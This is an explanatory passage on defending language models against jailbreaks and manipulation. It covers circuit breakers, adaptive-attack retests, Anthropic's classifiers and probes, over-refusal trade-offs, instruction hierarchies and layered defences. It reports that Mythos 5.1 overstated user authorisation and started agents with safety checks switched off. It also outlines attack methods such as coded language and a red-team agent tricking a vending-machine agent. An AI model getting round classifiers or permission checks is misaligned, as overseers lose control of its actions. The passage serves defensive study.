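Training GPT-Red took as much computation as some of OpenAI's largest runs of post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Once trained, GPT-5.6 needs no extra computation to answer. OpenAI also says it found no loss of ordinary abilities in its own tests, and no sign that the model resists attacks by refusing legitimate requests. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) also train attacker and defender together, using a reinforcement-learning algorithm that earlier researchers had found unstable for this purpose.

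Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, disrupt the activations behind a harmful reply. Training compares the new model's activations with the original model's. In simplified form:

loss = *a* × (similarity on harmful replies) + *b* × (difference on harmless replies)

To lower the loss, the new model has to represent harmless replies much as the original model does, but represent harmful replies differently, which makes it hard to continue them coherently. The numbers *a* and *b* set the balance between these two aims. In principle, this training can stop a harmful reply even after the model has begun with "Sure", where ordinary refusal training is weak.

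Circuit breakers add no computation when the model answers, but they could worsen harmless replies on subjects close to harmful ones. They have also worked much better against single-message attacks than against Crescendo, which builds up gradually over a conversation.

### Testing defences against attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because nobody has attacked it properly. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences, including circuit breakers and the training meant to make Meta-SecAlign ignore planted instructions. Most of the original studies had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, and none of the defences proved robust.

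Some of these defences only change the prompt. One marks the trusted text with special delimiters, and another repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Both add only a few tokens. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. A third defence adds an optimised safety prompt, and adaptive attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

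The original studies had mostly reused attack prompts written before the defence existed, or run a general method such as GCG without adapting it to the defence. Nasr and colleagues used automated search, reinforcement learning and gradient-based methods, and held a competition with more than 500 human attackers. In one comparison, the human attackers succeeded in every scenario, while fixed attacks succeeded in none. The researchers also checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely exploited flaws in the scoring.

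Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of computation because they wanted to know whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take to break. Their results therefore don't mean that 90% of ordinary attackers would succeed. A defence that needs few resources may still be worth having if it blocks old jailbreaks that people paste in. Nasr and colleagues also tested each defence alone, often on different benchmarks, so their figures don't show which defences are stronger or how well several would work together.

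### Classifiers around the model

A safety classifier only has to recognise harmful text, so attackers can't exploit the conflict between being helpful and being safe as easily as they can in the main model.

Anthropic trains its classifiers from a "constitution", a written description of what is allowed and forbidden in a subject. A language model uses it to generate many example conversations, and the classifier learns from them. The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had one classifier for prompts and another that checked replies as the model wrote them. The reply classifier could stop GCG and many-shot attacks, because a harmful answer is recognisable however the attacker obtained it. This system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

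In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could scatter a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded language. If the user and the chatbot had agreed that "teapot" meant "jerk", a classifier that checked only the reply would not flag "you are a teapot." Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt. It cost 50% more to run than the two separate classifiers.

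Disguises like these also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A classifier can therefore limit the harm even from attacks that get past it, because the disguise they need makes the model's answers worse. But Zhu and colleagues found much smaller losses with some attacks on newer models, so developers can't rely on this.

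To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues added a linear probe, which reuses activations the main model has already computed:

P(harmful) = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *a* is the list of activations at a token, *w* and *b* are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the score in brackets into a probability. During training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so one odd word couldn't trigger a block. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimated a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

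In the final system, the probe screens every conversation and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, and the system blocks anything with a combined score above 0. If the probe gives a score of 2 and the classifier gives −4 (invented numbers), the combined score is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, and the answer goes through. The probe can be oversensitive without causing many refusals because flagging an exchange only triggers a check by the classifier.

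The researchers paid people to attack four versions of the system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Relative computation | High-risk vulnerabilities | Real traffic refused |
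|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs about a fortieth as much computation as the single exchange classifier, and about a twenty-ninth as much as the older design. If the older design still increased total computation by about 23%, the final system would increase it by less than 1%.

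The refusal rate of 0.05% is lower than the 0.38% reported in 2025, but most of the difference probably has causes other than the change in design, because the older design refused only 0.073% in the newer comparison. Some of the refused traffic may also have been harmful, in which case the rate of false refusals is below 0.05%.

The evidence that the final system is more robust is weaker than the evidence that it costs less to run. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, a system with that same rate would still produce one or none about 12% of the time. Still, after an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks, nobody had found a universal jailbreak that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without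 a probe, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

### The safety margin

A classifier produces a score, and its developer decides how high that score must be before the system blocks a request. Anthropic deliberately sets this threshold low enough to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this extra blocking a safety margin. A wider margin blocks more harmful requests but also more legitimate ones. With a wider margin, a jailbreak that only slightly lowers the score may unblock only borderline requests. Anthropic made the cybersecurity margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

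Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that defenders also do, such as testing a network by breaking into it. They also block many low-risk requests, such as looking for software flaws that other tools can already find. They aren't meant to block benign uses, such as ordinary debugging, but sometimes do.

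Most requests are harmless, so even a very accurate classifier can block more legitimate requests than harmful ones. Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Share of legitimate requests blocked | 0.05% | 1% |
| Number of legitimate requests blocked | 500 | 9,999 |
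| Legitimate share of all blocked requests | 84% | 99% |

Even with the narrow margin, five out of six blocked requests are legitimate. The wide margin stops four more harmful requests and blocks about 9,500 more legitimate ones, or nearly 2,400 for each extra harmful request stopped. That trade-off would be absurd if the harmful requests were for insults, but it might be reasonable if they were for help with a biological weapon.

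*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, this reduced the number of diverted biology requests by about 85%. Better training can reduce both missed harmful requests and wrongly blocked harmless ones, whereas moving the classifier's threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

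Independent tests also triggered the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. On a test of longer tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 handled itself and 17.6% for those the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The diverted tasks may have been harder, so this gap doesn't show exactly how much the safeguards reduced performance.

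The false refusals also lose business. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models as saying that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios also reports that some users of the September models could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic still gave Fable 5.1 a wide margin because it is better at hacking, and expects the model's safeguards to trigger more often than those of Opus 5.

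Developers also have to decide whether to tell users when a safeguard has acted. Anthropic at first hid Fable 5's safeguards against requests about developing frontier language models. In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, the company explained that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. But users can't tell whether a hidden safeguard has affected an answer. After complaints, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. It told Fortune (2026) that users might experience more false positives while it refined them.

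### Limits inside the application

Models can be trained to follow an instruction hierarchy, which typically ranks the developer's instructions above the user's and the user's above any in a web page. The application helps by labelling the source of each piece of text. The hierarchy addresses prompt injection and users who pretend to be the operator. Timm and colleagues recommend training models to reason about conflicting instructions before they act, so that a user can't switch off safety behaviour just by giving the model a new role. The extra reasoning takes time, and a model that applied the hierarchy too rigidly might ignore the instructions in a recipe that its user had asked it to follow.

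A model learns to follow a hierarchy, and it can fail to do so. Permissions limit what an agent can do regardless of the model's judgement. An agent that can read email but has no tool for sending data anywhere can't leak a message, however an attacker words the request.

OpenAI describes a case where tighter permissions would have helped. It had GPT-Red attack an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for the same price, and cancel another customer's order. The system enforced its minimum price of $0.50, but that minimum was far too low. A minimum equal to what the shop had paid for each item would have prevented the first two losses, though a clearance sale below that price would then need a person's approval. A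 rule that only the buyer can cancel an order, enforced by a separate login, would have prevented the cancellation.

Software outside the model's control has to enforce such limits. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with the checks switched off. This behaviour occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. The model was trying to complete the user's task, but an attacker who can persuade an agent to pursue a goal may benefit from the same behaviour.

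An application can also ask a person to confirm consequential actions, such as payments. This takes time, and people who have to confirm everything soon stop reading the requests. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and only two involve money, asking about those two is far more useful than asking about all 200. The request also has to show what the agent may have missed. "Buy kettle B for £38?" sounds reasonable to a user who doesn't know that kettle A also meets his requirements and costs £32.

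### Which defences work against persuasion?

A classifier can help against persuasion when the subject is forbidden. Flattery may make a model more willing to explain how to build a weapon, but the classifier can recognise the explanation just as easily. The user therefore has to persuade the model and get its answer past the classifier.

A filter may find nothing to block in a misleading argument for a permitted choice. An advertisement for kettle B is ordinary text, and buying kettle B is an ordinary action. The purchase is a mistake only because the user asked for the cheapest suitable kettle and another one costs less. To catch it, a filter would have to check the user's instructions and compare the products, which is the agent's own job. Perplexity filters don't help either, because good sales copy reads like normal prose.

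Filters also cover only the subjects their developers choose. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5 exclude fraud and scams, including social engineering (manipulating people) that doesn't involve malware or another cyber context. Separate classifiers cover some of the omitted subjects. In Franco's tests, Fable 5 was much weaker on misinformation than on cybersecurity, which fits the idea that protection depends heavily on the subject.

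Training against injections doesn't necessarily make a model harder to persuade. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is its most robust model so far on an outside test of prompt injection, but that it accepts claims of authorisation it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. A model can learn to ignore orders in a web page and still accept a user's claim that his boss has approved the request.

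The application can sometimes be designed so that the model doesn't have to judge such claims. A criminal and a hired security tester may send exactly the same request, so what matters is who is asking and who has authorised the work. Anthropic offers looser safeguards to users it has vetted through verification programmes. A false claim in the prompt doesn't change an account's permissions. The drawback is that some legitimate users have to wait for approval or can't get it.

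A shopping application could do something similar by taking prices, sizes and guarantees from a checked database and keeping the seller's slogans away from the agent. But the agent would then miss some useful information, such as an honest warning that a kettle is noisy. When the model has to judge an argument itself, balanced persuasion training can help it accept good corrections and resist bad ones. In Tan and colleagues' tests, however, the training worked much better on safety questions than on difficult factual ones.

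### The case for several layers

Timm and colleagues recommend combining defences so that an attack that gets past one may be stopped by another. They suggest filters on prompts and replies, monitors on the model's activations and written reasoning, and a stronger instruction hierarchy. Monitoring the reasoning could reveal that a model is complying with a harmful request even if its final answer is encoded. They also want developers to test combinations of attack techniques, which often work better than single ones.

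Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate requests (invented figures). If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three, but together the layers block about 3% of legitimate requests. If all three miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, so adding similar layers helps little. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a separate classifier made more independent mistakes than two separate classifiers did. In their final system, the probe passes suspicious conversations on instead of blocking them, so false refusals don't add up.

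FAR.AI's test results are encouraging for this approach but don't prove that it works. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and Timm and colleagues credit more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced several layers with ChatGPT Agent that July. But Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differ from Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in many other ways. To find out which layers matter, researchers would have to remove them one at a time, which outsiders usually can't do.

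The tests also covered only fixed attacks in chat conversations about weapons and hacking. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks but tested each defence alone. Neither study shows how well a full set of layers would work against attackers who adapt to all of them.

FAR.AI's count of jailbreaks also doesn't measure how often a model refuses legitimate users, so a model that refused every chemistry question would pass the chemistry part of the test. Timm and colleagues tested Fable 5 in mid-July, before Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier that had blocked almost all biology queries at launch. Fable 5's perfect result in biology may therefore partly reflect broad blocking rather than an ability to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.
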